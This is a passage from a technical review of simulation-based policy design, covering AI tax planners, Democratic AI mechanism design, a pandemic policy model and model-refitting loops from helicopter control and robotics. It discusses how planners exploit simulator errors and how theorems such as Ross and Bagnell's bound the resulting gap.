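Each earner's utility is

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is the earner's money, L is its total labour, and η determines how quickly extra money loses its value. The earners learn their behaviour, but the modeler chooses η, and a simplified case shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose an earner has a fixed wage, pays a flat tax *t* and gets nothing back from the government. If η is between 0 and 1, the amount of labour that maximizes utility gives an income proportional to

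(1 − t)^((1−η)/η).

The taxpayers in the worked example followed the same formula, with an elasticity *e* in place of (1 − η)/η. Setting η to 0.8 gives their elasticity of 0.25. A planner that maximizes revenue picks a rate of 1/(1 + e), which in this case equals η, so setting η to 0.8 produces a tax of 80% and setting it to 0.5 produces 50%. The modeler's choice of η therefore determines the planner's tax rate, even though the earners relearn their behaviour whenever the tax changes.

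The claim that this method escapes the Lucas critique is right about incentives but not about the earners' goals, options and reasoning, which the modeler still chooses. When the top tax rates were lower than the middle ones, the highest-skilled earner learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced its average tax rate. It could do this only because the simulator let it choose when to work, and it could not have learned to move income into a company, however long it trained, because the simulator had none.

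### Testing the taxes on people

For the human experiments, Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Groups of four moved figures around the simulator's map, gathering wood and stone and building houses. Participants played five-minute games in random order, one without taxes, one with the 2018 US federal rates, one with the Saez tax and one with a schedule from the planner. They received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility in the games.

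In simulation, the planner had changed tax rates from year to year and beaten the Saez tax by 16% on equality multiplied by productivity. The human participants faced a simpler, fixed schedule called Camelback, which had roughly matched the Saez tax in simulation and taxed middle incomes more heavily than the alternatives. The researchers also simplified the game. They removed trading because none of the trading screens they tried was usable enough, and they charged a labour cost only for building. Participants earned less than the simulated people, so the researchers cut the income thresholds of the tax brackets to a third.

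The first batch had 58 participants and 57 games, and the second had 57 participants and 68 games. Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 games with very low output. In the first batch, Camelback did about as well as the Saez and federal taxes, and significantly better than no taxes, on equality multiplied by productivity. In the second, it did significantly better than all three on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer players.

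Camelback thus carried over to people about as well as the simulation had suggested, but the evidence is weaker than it would appear from the number of games. The statistical test for the first batch counted each participant separately, although the four people in a game share one level of equality and productivity. To remove games with lost connections or idle players, the researchers also selected games by their output, which is part of what they were measuring. But people who obstruct each other also produce little, so this selection may have removed some of the behaviour that differed most from the simulation.

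The clearest difference was that people blocked others from reaching wood and stone, and some found ways to trap another player in a corner. The simulated earners had learned not to spend time on this, partly because they could profit by trading with their neighbours. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people blocked each other partly because they could not trade, and partly because keeping resources to oneself seems like a good strategy. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because only the simulated earners could trade. Training new earners in the game without trade would help. If they also learned to block, the lack of trade would explain the difference; otherwise, the modeler would have to look at people's goals or reasoning.

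The experiment also included a display that showed participants how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax year. This made the results less variable, but it hid some of the imperfect reasoning the experiment could have measured. Few real taxpayers have such a display. Even with it, participants often achieved less utility than the simulated earners.

Zheng and colleagues did not retrain the planner after these experiments or add blocking to the earners' behaviour. They say future simulations should include, among other things, concern for other people.

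### Robustness tests in a pandemic model

Experiments with people are not always possible. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applies the two-level method to the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States. The planner is the federal government, which decides how much to pay citizens directly. The agents that relearn their behaviour are 51 governors, one for each state and Washington, D.C., who choose among ten levels of restrictions.

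The model represents ordinary people only as formulas fitted to data. Restrictions change the rate of transmission by a fixed amount after 29 days, and tightening them raises unemployment. Only the governors adapt to new policies, so the Lucas critique still applies to the citizens, whose behaviour spreads the disease. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that people may tire of restrictions and comply less the second time, but the model leaves this out.

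The model was fitted to data from 2020. For the first four months of 2021, it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths. In this simulation, the trained policies raised the federal government's measure of welfare by 4.7% compared with the policies governments actually followed.

To see whether that gain depended on calibration errors, the researchers tested the same policies with the effect of restrictions on transmission up to 15% weaker or stronger, and the effect on unemployment up to 50% weaker or stronger. The gain survived most combinations but disappeared in some of the more extreme ones. This is evidence that moderate errors in those two numbers would not eliminate the gain. But like the test that varied the tax simulator's elasticity, it cannot reveal behaviour that the model lacks, such as people tiring of restrictions. And because the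 researchers did not retrain the policies, no planner searched the altered model for exploits.

Another of the planner's results looks more like a possible exploit. The planner spent $35 billion on average with the usual priorities, compared with $630 billion under the real policies. When Trott and colleagues gave health four times its usual weight relative to the economy in the federal government's score, spending rose to $4.4 trillion. The payments worked because the simulated governors counted them as economic output. Extra unemployment then lowered the governors' scores less, so they imposed stricter rules and fewer people died. Trott and colleagues call this link a modeling assumption, and present the result as a way to align the states' incentives with the nation's. A modeler looking for bugs would want evidence that real governors respond this way before trusting a policy that spends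 trillions of dollars to get that response.

In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that results from simulated economies are "always bounded by the plausibility of the model" and by how reliably it fits the data. The review's authors include members of both research groups.

### Virtual players that copy people

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) started from data on a ten-round investment game for four players. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, up to 10. Players put as many coins as they like into a shared fund and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a planner divides it among the players.

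If the planner always splits the fund equally, a contributed coin turns into 1.6 coins, and the contributor gets back only 0.4. Each player earns more by keeping the coin, although the group earns more if everyone contributes. Contributions therefore tend to fall over the ten rounds. After playing under two different planners, people vote for the one they would rather play with again. The DeepMind planner's score was the number of votes it won.

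A preprint of the same work, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), describes the virtual players. Each is a neural network that receives 16 numbers per round: every player's coins, last contribution, that contribution as a share of their coins, and last payout. A small memory carries information from earlier rounds. The network outputs a probability for each possible contribution from 0 to 10 coins. The researchers trained it to predict what real players did next, using pilot games with about 4,000 participants, and checked it on 384 others.

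Voting followed a separate formula. A virtual player votes for planner A over planner B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−1.4(r_A − r_B))),

where r is the player's total payout under each planner, relative to the coins they received. The researchers chose this measure because it had best predicted votes in the pilot games.

Virtual players of this kind have no goal, so they cannot have the wrong one. The network can learn to imitate people's generosity, suspicion or carelessness without anyone having to describe these traits. But it learns only from situations people have already faced. If a planner offers payouts unlike any in the recorded games, the network has to extrapolate how people would respond.

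In response, the researchers tested the planner on new people, added those games to the data, retrained the virtual players, and trained the planner again. The pilot data included games with earlier versions of the planner. Koster and colleagues say they repeated this procedure to reach the final planner, but the preprint doesn't report the number of rounds or how the virtual players' errors changed between rounds, so it provides no evidence about whether the process was converging.

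### Predicted votes and real votes

In Koster and colleagues' main experiment, 2,508 people compared the final planner with three simple rules. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule shares the fund according to the fraction of their coins that each player contributed, so a poor player who gives everything gets as much as a rich player who does the same. The planner won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

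The preprint also reports how the virtual players voted. The table shows the percentage of votes the planner won against each rule, first among virtual players and then among real ones.

| Coins for each of the three other players | Strict egalitarian: virtual / real | Libertarian: virtual / real | Liberal egalitarian: virtual / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.5 / 56.8 | 60.6 / 62.1 | 51.3 / 43.5 |
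| 4 | 61.7 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 66.6 | 51.0 / 51.8 |
| 6 | 64.4 / 62.8 | 53.0 / 58.3 | 51.6 / 58.2 |
| 8 | 64.2 / 68.8 | 52.3 / 57.5 | 51.5 / 51.1 |
| 10 | 67.5 / 70.7 | 52.1 / 59.9 | 51.9 / 64.5 |

The planner won a larger share of the vote from real people than from the virtual players in 11 of the 15 comparisons, although the optimizer's curse would lead one to expect predictions that were too high. Averaged over the five rows, its real vote share against each rule was two to six percentage points higher than predicted. The simulation also ranked the three rules correctly, from easiest to hardest to beat. Its predictions were no worse when the other players received 6 or 8 coins, two conditions that the pilot games had not included.

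One error reversed the result. When the other players received only 2 coins, the virtual players slightly preferred the planner to the liberal egalitarian rule, but 56.5% of real votes went to the rule. The simulation overestimated the planner's support by almost eight points. Part of this error could be chance, especially since the four people in a game share the same experience and tend to vote alike. The largest error in the table, almost 13 points, occurred when all players received 10 coins, and there the simulation underestimated the planner's support.

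Koster and colleagues found one likely reason for such errors when they analysed the real votes. The voting formula included only relative payouts, but in contests against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, people's votes also depended on the absolute number of coins they received and on something the analysis did not identify. A modeler could try to repair this specific fault, but the preprint reports no new planner trained with a better formula.

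### A planner trained on self-interested players

The DeepMind group also tested what happens when a planner trains on the wrong kind of simulated people. They built "rational" players without using human data on how much people contribute. Each player started with a random level of generosity, and after every round it changed its contribution in the direction that would increase its own return if the others didn't change theirs. The researchers trained a second planner on these players and let 736 people compare it with the first.

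When the players had unequal numbers of coins, the second planner paid most of the fund to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. With real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and even the poorer players suffered. Koster and colleagues report that, overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the planner trained on imitations of people. When everyone received the same number of coins, the two planners did about equally well.

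This comes close to a diagnosed exploit, because the researchers could see where the policy failed. The simulated rich players presumably kept contributing for longer than real ones did, since otherwise the planner would not have learned to neglect them. But the researchers had planned the comparison in advance, and they did not repair the rational players, because they already had virtual players that worked better.

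The result is also weak evidence about the earners in the AI Economist, because the rational players look only one round ahead, whereas those earners learned over hundreds of millions of steps to plan across ten tax years. A fair comparison of relearning with imitation would require building both kinds of player for the same game.

### The common-pool study

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a later study by members of the DeepMind group, documents their retraining more fully. It uses a game in which the money can run out. A shared pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round the planner hands out some or all of it to four players, who decide how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, so the pool does not shrink if players return at least 1/1.4, or about 71%, of what they receive.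 The planner's score is the total that players keep over 40 rounds.

The virtual players again imitated people. Their networks had a memory and received nine numbers per round: the four current offers, the four previous contributions and the size of the pool. The researchers trained three successive planners.

| Planner | Human games available for training | Later games with people |
|---|---|---|
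| M0 | 303 games under simple rules | 234 pilot games |
| M1 | 537, including the games with M0 | Two experiments with 40 groups each |
| M2 | 990, including games with M1 | One experiment with 80 groups, and one with 40 groups that played three games each |

In the first experiment, M1 produced about 150% more for the players than the best simple rule, which shared the pool in proportion to what each player had last returned. Under that rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing from then on. M1 also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually readmitted them within about five rounds. On several measures, including total earnings and inequality, the results with people closely matched the range predicted from simulations with virtual players.

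A simple rule modelled on M1 provided a harder test. It divides the pool partly equally and partly in proportion to past returns, giving equal sharing a weight of

w = (R/200)^22,

where R is the size of the pool. The weight is 1 when the pool is full, 0.32 when it is 95% full and only 0.10 when it is 90% full. The virtual players had never encountered this rule, but they correctly predicted that it would do about as well as M1. The researchers had also chosen the exponent of 22 because it scored highest in simulation, so this was a chance for an exploit to appear, and none did. That is some evidence that the virtual players were accurate beyond the planner's own policies. It would be stronger if the rule had not been designed to resemble M1.

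Other predictions remain untested. Simulations with the virtual players predicted that games under M1 would last 271 rounds on average if they could continue, but the human games stopped after 40.

For M2, Koster and colleagues trained new virtual players on all the games played so far. Real players earned significantly more under M2 than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal, roughly as the new virtual players had predicted. The participants nevertheless preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

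It is hard to tell how much the retraining helped. M1 had tied with the simple rule, but that experiment had half as many groups per planner and could have missed a small advantage. The researchers never tested M1 and M2 against each other with human players. They had also enlarged the virtual players' networks and changed the planner's memory, so the new data may not account for all of any improvement.

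The last experiment tested whether people would learn to take advantage of M2. Forty groups played three games in a row with M2, and another forty played three under the proportional rule. Earnings rose from the first game to the third with M2 and fell under the proportional rule. So people did not adapt in a way that made the planner fail, at least over three games.

### Retraining without a diagnosed exploit

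None of these studies reports an exploit together with a diagnosis and repair of the fault behind it. Zheng and colleagues noticed the blocking but did not change the simulated earners. The DeepMind group repaired its virtual players by retraining them, but it did so because it had collected new games, and its papers do not name a policy whose failure prompted the work.

Retraining of this kind is mostly a refit, but a flexible network can pick up behaviour that nobody has described. If people return less after the planner excludes them, the network can learn this from the new games without the researchers noticing. However, nobody knows which errors a round of retraining has corrected, and there is no specific failure to turn into a regression test. A modeler could combine the two approaches by using the simulated and real votes in the investment game. They could start with the condition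 where the liberal egalitarian rule unexpectedly won, compare the contributions of real and virtual players round by round, and find out whether the error came from the virtual players' contributions or their votes.

New games can correct a simulation only where the researchers record and keep what players do. In the common-pool study, Koster and colleagues left out every game in which a player dropped out, about 10% of games, both when they trained the virtual players and when they analysed the results. Many of those players may have lost their connection. But if a planner's offers made people leave, its results would not have reflected this in either the simulation or the human test.

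## A helicopter model refitted to its own controller's failures

The DeepMind group retrained its virtual players on games that people had played under its own planners, but had no theory of whether more rounds would help. Roboticists have proved theorems about a similar loop they developed for radio-controlled helicopters. The simulator is a model that predicts the helicopter's motion from its current state and the pilot's controls. The planner computes a flight controller (a rule for setting the controls) that scores as well as possible in that model.

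### Learning from failed flights

An algorithm that has to control an unfamiliar machine usually explores first, trying actions whose effects its model predicts poorly. With a helicopter, this can cause a crash. Abbeel and Ng (2005) recall in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that their first crash happened when a human pilot explored the limits of the controls so aggressively that the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. They proposed a loop with no deliberate exploration.

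1. A teacher, such as a human pilot, demonstrates the task several times.
2. Fit a model to all the flights recorded so far.
3. Compute the controller that scores best in the model.
4. Fly the real helicopter with that controller.
5. If it does about as well as the teacher, stop. Otherwise, add the failed flights to the data and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng point out that control engineers often did something similar by hand. When a controller worked in simulation but failed in reality, they adjusted the simulator until it predicted the failure.

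Each failure in this loop means that the model overestimated the controller's performance. The planner could have copied the teacher, so the controller it chose must score at least as well as the teacher in the model. The model predicts the teacher's score accurately because it was fitted to the teacher's flights, but in reality the controller flew clearly worse than the teacher. The model can overestimate the controller in this way only if the controller often enters situations where the model's predictions are wrong, and the failed flights provide data from those situations.

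The same reasoning shows that the number of failures is limited. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the model can be badly wrong about a combination of the two only until the helicopter has tried it often enough. In every failed round, the helicopter has some minimum chance of trying a combination the model still gets wrong. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with high probability, the number of rounds grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of situations and actions, the length of the task and the precision required.

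This limit is far too loose for planning. Consider​ing a toy system with ten situations, two actions and ten steps, where each step earns at most one point and the controller may fall one point short of the teacher, their formula allows about eight trillion rounds at 95% confidence.

A second proof covers systems with continuous motion, where the next state is a linear function of the controls and known features of the current state, plus noise. Failed flights can add data from almost anywhere, so the proof allows an adversary to choose those flights. The model stays accurate for the teacher's flights because the true parameter values fit all the data, and values that fit the teacher's flights poorly cannot make up the difference by fitting the other data better.

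Both proofs therefore require the true system to be in the model class. If it isn't, fitting new data can make correct predictions wrong, as happened in the tax loop that settled on an inferior rate. The guarantee is also only relative to the teacher. If the model predicts too low a reward for a better way to fly, the planner may never select it.

### Flights with a real helicopter

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used the loop on a real 13-pound helicopter, which flew flips, rolls and funnels. In a funnel, the helicopter pitches steeply and flies sideways in a circle, with its nose or tail pointing to the centre. A model fitted to five minutes of a pilot's flying was good enough for the flips and rolls without refitting. The funnels took two rounds of refitting, and the team never needed more than three.

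The first controllers switched rapidly between high and low control settings, which made the real helicopter unstable. The team fixed this by penalizing control changes in the score, without changing the model. The planner then avoided rapid switching, but the model was no better at predicting its effects.

*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) reports errors of up to 3*g* in predicted vertical acceleration during more violent manoeuvres. The errors came from the structure of the model, which treated the helicopter as a rigid body and left out the air set in motion by its rotor, although that air strongly affects how the helicopter flies.

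Repairing the model's structure would have meant adding the airflow, which the researchers considered hard to measure or model. Instead, they fitted separate parameters for each moment of a manoeuvre, giving the most weight to data recorded within a second or two of that moment. This works if the air behaves similarly each time the helicopter reaches the same point. When they added data from the helicopter's own flights and refitted the model, the helicopter's typical position error over a whole airshow fell from 3.29 to 1.75 metres. They say that the 2005 assumption of a correct model is "highly unlikely to hold true" for a real helicopter, although the procedure worked very well.

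These models are accurate only near the path the helicopter flies. The researchers accepted this overfitting because the controller is meant to keep the helicopter on that path. A tax model accurate only near one rate would be of little use to a government that wanted to compare rates.

### Keeping half the data for exploration

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the model class contains the true dynamics. They first analysed a method called Batch, which collects exploration data, fits a model once and computes a controller. Where the exploration data are sparse, the model may greatly underestimate the cost of flying, and the planner then tends to choose a controller that steers the helicopter into those situations.

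Their own method extends DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, an algorithm that Ross and others had designed for imitating experts.

1. Choose a source of exploration data, ideally one that covers the situations a good controller would meet. It could be an expert's flights or points close to the desired path.
2. Start with a rough model and compute the best controller for it.
3. Collect a batch of observations from the real system. For each one, toss a coin to decide whether to take it from the exploration source or from a run of the current controller.
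4. Add the batch to all the earlier data and refit the model to the whole pool.
5. Compute the best controller for the new model and return to step 3.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the controller that performed best in reality.

The coin toss is the main change from the 2005 loop, which collected the teacher's flights only at the start. If every round adds the same amount of data, those flights make up 2% of the pool after 50 rounds. A model that cannot fit everything may fit them poorly in order to fit the recent flights better. In Ross and Bagnell's version, exploration data always make up about half the pool.

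To see why the loop needs both kinds of data, let J(π) be the real cost of a controller π, where lower is better, and let Ĵ(π) be the cost the model predicts. Compare the planner's choice π̂ with any alternative π′:

J(π̂) − J(π′) = [J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π′)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)].

The brackets contain, in order, the model's optimistic error about the chosen controller, any shortfall in the planner's search, and the model's pessimistic error about the alternative. *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) breaks down Ross and Bagnell's analysis this way. Runs of the current controller reduce the optimistic error, and exploration data reduce the pessimistic one. The tax loop had no exploration data, so it never corrected the model's pessimistic error about a 50% rate.

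### No-regret learning

Ordinary statistical guarantees require all the data to come from the same source. Here the source changes every round, because each new model leads to a new controller, which takes the helicopter into new situations. Ross and Bagnell therefore used a theory of learning that requires no assumption about where the next batch comes from.

In each round, the learner commits to a model, receives a batch of data and records how badly the model predicted it. Regret is the learner's average error over many rounds minus the average error of the single model that would have done best on all the batches. If the learner's average error is 0.30 and the best fixed model's is 0.25, the regret is 0.05. A method is called no-regret if its regret is guaranteed to shrink towards zero as the rounds go on.

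For many kinds of model, refitting to all the data so far is a no-regret method, provided the fit includes a small penalty for extreme parameter values. Such a method guarantees only that its predictions will be about as good as those of the best model in the class, so they can still be poor if every model in the class is poor.

### The guarantee

Ross and Bagnell's main result, their Theorem 4.1, concerns the best controller found in any round, π̂. For every alternative controller π′,

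J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_oc + c · H · (ε_mdl + ε_rgt).

| Term | Meaning | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_oc, optimization error | How far the planner's controllers fell short of π′ in the models, on average | A better planner |
| c, coverage | The largest ratio between how often π′ meets a situation and action and how often the exploration data include them | Exploration data closer to what π′ does |
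| ε_mdl, model error | The prediction error of the best single model in the class on the data from all rounds | A better model class |
| ε_rgt, regret | The learner's extra error compared with that model | More rounds |

The factor H converts errors in predicting one step into errors in total cost. It equals γC/(1 − γ)², where C is the range of possible costs per step and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight.

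Coverage matters most when the goal is to find an unfamiliar policy. If a good controller spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 2% of the exploration data, c is at least 5. If the data never include that situation, c is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee relative to that controller. A government would be in this position if the best tax rate were 50% and its records covered only lower rates.

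The corresponding result for Batch also includes a coverage ratio for the controller the planner picks. Nobody can know that controller in advance, and the ratio can be arbitrarily large. DAgger removes this ratio by collecting data from each controller as the planner produces it. The theorem still does not cover controllers that neither the planner nor the exploration source tries, whereas Dann and colleagues seek worst-case guarantees over all policies.

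Regret typically falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. More rounds cannot remove the model error, and even a small error can make the guarantee weak. With a discount factor of 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the total cost is at most 100 and H is 9,900. If c is 5 and the average model error is 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 2, the controller's total cost could be almost 50 higher than the alternative's under the theorem. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting how well a controller will fly.

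The theorem also does not guarantee that the controllers converge. Ross and Bagnell say that the last controller often performs as well as the best, but they can prove this only if successive controllers eventually lead the helicopter into similar situations. Otherwise, the modeler has to test the controllers and keep the best, or pick one at random for each flight, which has the same guarantee as keeping the best.

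### A good policy or a better model class

Ross and Bagnell conclude that either the loop finds a good controller or no model in the class fits the pooled data well, in which case the modeler needs a better class. With Batch, the modeler gets no such warning, because the model can fit the exploration data closely and still produce a bad controller.

This gives the modeler a rule for choosing between a refit and a structural repair. If the planner keeps finding exploits and the best fit to the pooled data is still poor, more refitting will not help. The modeler still has to work out which mechanism is missing, such as airflow or tax shelters, because the poor fit does not identify it.

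The rule depends on a good planner. Talvitie (2015) shows in *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* that DAgger may perform poorly when the planner's policy is much worse than the best policy in the model, as is often the case in complex problems. A poor result could therefore come from the planner even if the model class is adequate.

It can also be hard to tell whether a fit is poor. The theorem uses the distance between the predicted and true probabilities of what happens next, but a modeler sees only what happened. Large prediction errors could mean that the model is wrong or that the system is noisy. These explanations are especially hard to separate when modeling people, whose choices vary for many reasons that no model includes.

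Even when no model in the existing class fits well, one may be good enough for the planner to find the right policy. Vemula and colleagues give an example in which only the first of many decisions matters. One model is right about that decision and wrong about everything after it, while another is wrong only about the first decision. The second model has the lower average error, so the usual fitting method selects it and the planner makes the wrong choice. In a small experiment, Ross and Bagnell's method ended up with the second model every time.

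Vemula and colleagues instead scored each model by how much its errors changed the predicted future cost, and the learner then chose the useful model more often. So a modeler may be able to change how the model is fitted instead of adding a mechanism. But this score requires accurately calculating each policy's future cost in the model, which is difficult in large systems.

### Hovering and the nose-in funnel

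Ross and Bagnell tested their method with a helicopter simulator from Abbeel and Ng's work, which stood in for the real system. The simulator describes the helicopter with 21 numbers and has four controls. The learner had to approximate the simulator with a linear model, starting from either a rough guess or a model of hovering.

| Task | Observations per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hover, no control delay | 100 | 50 |
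| Hover, controls delayed by one step | 100 | 100 |
| Nose-in funnel, four full circles | 500 | 100 |

The delay made the model class misspecified. The helicopter responded to earlier control settings, but the model received only the current state and controls, so no parameter values could make the model correct. For the funnel, the learner fitted a separate linear model for each time step.

The researchers ran DAgger and Batch with three sources of exploration data: points scattered around the desired path, flights by an expert controller, and flights by the same expert with random changes to its controls. They also ran the 2005 loop, which used expert flights only in the first round. They repeated every test 20 times.

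DAgger beat Batch on all three tasks, whichever exploration source they used. In the hovering tests, DAgger eventually performed well with every source, while Batch did so with only one of the three in each test. DAgger also learned to hover better than the expert, whose controller relied on a linear approximation that was accurate only close to a perfect hover. Noise and delay often pushed the helicopter outside that range, and DAgger fitted its model to the situations that occurred.

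The 2005 loop improved on its first hovering controller and then plateaued. In the funnel test it improved only slightly. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert flights after the first round. The result need not conflict with the same loop's success on a real helicopter, because the real tests ended after at most three rounds, when the pilot's flights probably still made up a good share of the data.

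A method with no model did much worse. It adjusted the controller directly after trial flights, and 100 observations per round were enough for only a small improvement. This is a good reason to use a simulator when trials are expensive, even if every available simulator is wrong.

Vemula and colleagues later repeated the helicopter test with a less thorough planner, which improved the controller only around the desired path instead of optimizing it fully in each new model. This planner produced better controllers from the same amount of data, with far less computation. Full optimization had left the planner freer to enter situations where the model was wrong.

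### The same loop in current robot learning

Robotics researchers now use this kind of loop with simulators that generate video of what a robot's camera would see. *Rollback* (2026) describes a typical error, in which a generated block stays upright when it should topple and the search counts the attempt as a success. Expert demonstrations contain few of the contacts that a robot makes when it blunders or tries something new, so the method keeps refitting the simulator as the robot's policy improves.

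In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) refitted their video simulator only once. They trained it on 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy, improved the policy inside it, and then refined the simulator with 1,000 attempts by the improved policy. For policies that started with one demonstration per task, the average success rate on a benchmark of robot tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. A rival method with the same budget of 2,500 attempts, but no second round of data, reached 50.9%. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of refitting, because *WoVR* also used a different video model and started many simulated attempts partway through a task to keep errors from building up.

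*Rollback* argues that a learned simulator can absorb new behaviour that a conventional physics engine cannot, because engineers can only tune the parameters of the engine's fixed equations. A flexible simulator could reduce the model error in Ross and Bagnell's theorem without anyone identifying the missing mechanism, but it would still need data from the situations where that mechanism matters.

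### Trials, stability and costs in social simulations

Ross and Bagnell's loop relies on quick, repeated trials. The 50 rounds of hovering used 5,000 observations, each covering a twentieth of a second, or about four minutes of motion in total. A government that set one tax rate a year would need 50 years for the same number of rounds. The millions of tax returns filed each year would all reflect the same rate. Officials would also have to collect half the data under taxes that the planner had not chosen, and they could not return the economy to its starting point after each trial.

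The three rounds on the real helicopter sound more practical, but they began with a pilot who could already fly it well. A government looking for a new kind of tax may have no good example to start from.

The real system must also stay the same from round to round, because the loop pools old and new data to learn one set of rules. A helicopter doesn't learn from being flown, but after a one-year tax of 90%, taxpayers would prepare for a second one, and the pooled data would describe two different responses to the same tax. A modeler could try to add people's expectations to the model, but expectations are harder to observe than a helicopter's position, and they don't repeat on every run as the airflow roughly does.

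Finally, the theorem assumes a known cost function, but even for the helicopter, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues had to write one. They combined 24 measures, such as errors in position and changes in the controls, and adjusted the weights by hand until the controller flew more like the pilot. They spent about an hour on the weights for the flip, then changed them again when the real helicopter oscillated. People disagree politically about how to weight health, income and equality, and these weights can greatly change the planner's choice, as the weight on health did in the pandemic model. Trott and colleagues had no expert's policy to show which weight was right.

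## A simulator trained against error-seeking policies

Dann and colleagues want a simulator that predicts the value of every policy, including those that Ross and Bagnell's guarantee leaves out. They turn the repair loop into a zero-sum game between a policy player, which picks the policy with the largest value gap, and a model player, which adjusts the simulator to shrink that gap. The policy player looks for errors, unlike the attackers that Coletta and colleagues proposed for market simulators, which would have looked for profit.

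### The game

The model player wants the simulator M̂ that solves

min over M̂ of max over π of |V_sim(π) − V_real(π)|.

The formula uses the absolute size of the value gap, so the policy player also looks for the pessimistic errors that an ordinary planner avoids.

In the tax example, repeated refitting ended with an elasticity of 0.57 and a tax rate of 64%, where the value gap was zero. A policy player looking for the largest gap would choose a tax rate of 90%, where the simulator predicts revenue of 0.24 but the government would collect 0.10.

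The model player would respond by raising the elasticity. This lowers the predicted revenue at 90%, but it also worsens the simulator's underestimate at 50%. At an elasticity of 0.65 the two errors are equal, at about 0.10, and no other elasticity gives a smaller maximum error. A planner that maximizes revenue in this simulator picks 61%, which would raise 0.378. That is more than the 0.358 from repeated refitting but less than the 0.420 available at 50%. The game finds the best compromise among the available models, but a modeler would still have to notice the remaining gap and add the tax shelters.

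### How quickly the gap can shrink

Dann and colleagues first analyse a version of the game with many rounds. In each round, the policy player chooses a policy and the model player supplies a simulator. The less likely the simulator considered what the policy really led to, the larger the model player's loss. Regret, as in the helicopter analysis, compares this loss with that of the best single simulator in the model class. Their Theorem 3 limits the average value gap over T rounds:

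average gap ≤ γR/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × √(½(ε + Regret/T)).

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the average loss of the best single simulator. As with the helicopter, more rounds can shrink the regret term but not ε. As stated, ε also includes the real system's randomness, which no simulator can remove. The proof drops a term that would subtract this randomness. Keeping that term would leave only the error of the model class.

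Even then the bound is loose. Suppose γ is 0.9 and R is 1, so a policy can earn at most 10. A simulator that gives a fair coin a 52% chance of heads at every step is nearly perfect, but the bound still allows a gap of 1.8. The bound also shrinks slowly because the regret is under a square root. Even if ε is zero, halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds, where without the square root it would take four times as many.

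Dann and colleagues trace the slow rate to maximum likelihood. In their example, an event has a 25% chance in most rounds and a 75% chance in a few. If those few make up a tenth of the rounds, the maximum-likelihood prediction approaches the average, 30%, and misses the true chance by 9 percentage points on average. A constant prediction of 25% would miss by only 5 points. They therefore propose fitting the simulator to a direct measure of the distance between predicted and real outcomes.

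### Rewarding an agent for prediction errors

Nobody can check every policy for its value gap, so the practical version of the game starts from errors in single steps. A critic learns to detect these errors by comparing real outcomes with simulated ones. Its score estimates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the distribution of real ones. If nothing is random, this is the distance between the predicted next state and the real one.

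An agent can then earn this error as its reward. It acts in the real system, but it collects points wherever the simulator would have predicted the next step badly. Dann and colleagues call this task the Error-MDP, after the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. Their Theorem 9 states that

max over π of |V_sim(π) − V_real(π)| ≤ γ · K · V*_err,

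where V*_err is the most error that any policy can accumulate. K measures how sharply the simulator's predicted future reward can change between neighbouring states. If the best error-seeking agent accumulates little error, no policy can have a large value gap. Bug finding thus becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and existing algorithms can work on it.

The paper calls this a duality and describes error seeking as the policy player's optimal strategy. But the theorem proves only an upper bound, and the policy that accumulates the most prediction error may not have the largest value gap. In the converged tax simulator, the largest revenue error is at 90%, but the largest error in reported income is at 50%, where the simulator predicts 0.67 and people would report 0.84. An agent rewarded for errors in predicted income would choose 50%, which happens to be the best rate.

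An agent rewarded for finding prediction errors could waste time on errors that don't affect the task. Dann and colleagues describe a room where a television shows static. The static never affects the task reward, so a simulator can leave it out and still evaluate every policy perfectly. But the error-seeking agent would have a reason to keep looking at the screen. They also worry that such an agent might study the chaotic movements of a robot that has already fallen over.

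In the policy-training experiments, the agent therefore received an equal mixture of task reward and error reward. This directs the search towards errors that competent policies are likely to encounter, but it partly gives up the goal of covering every policy.

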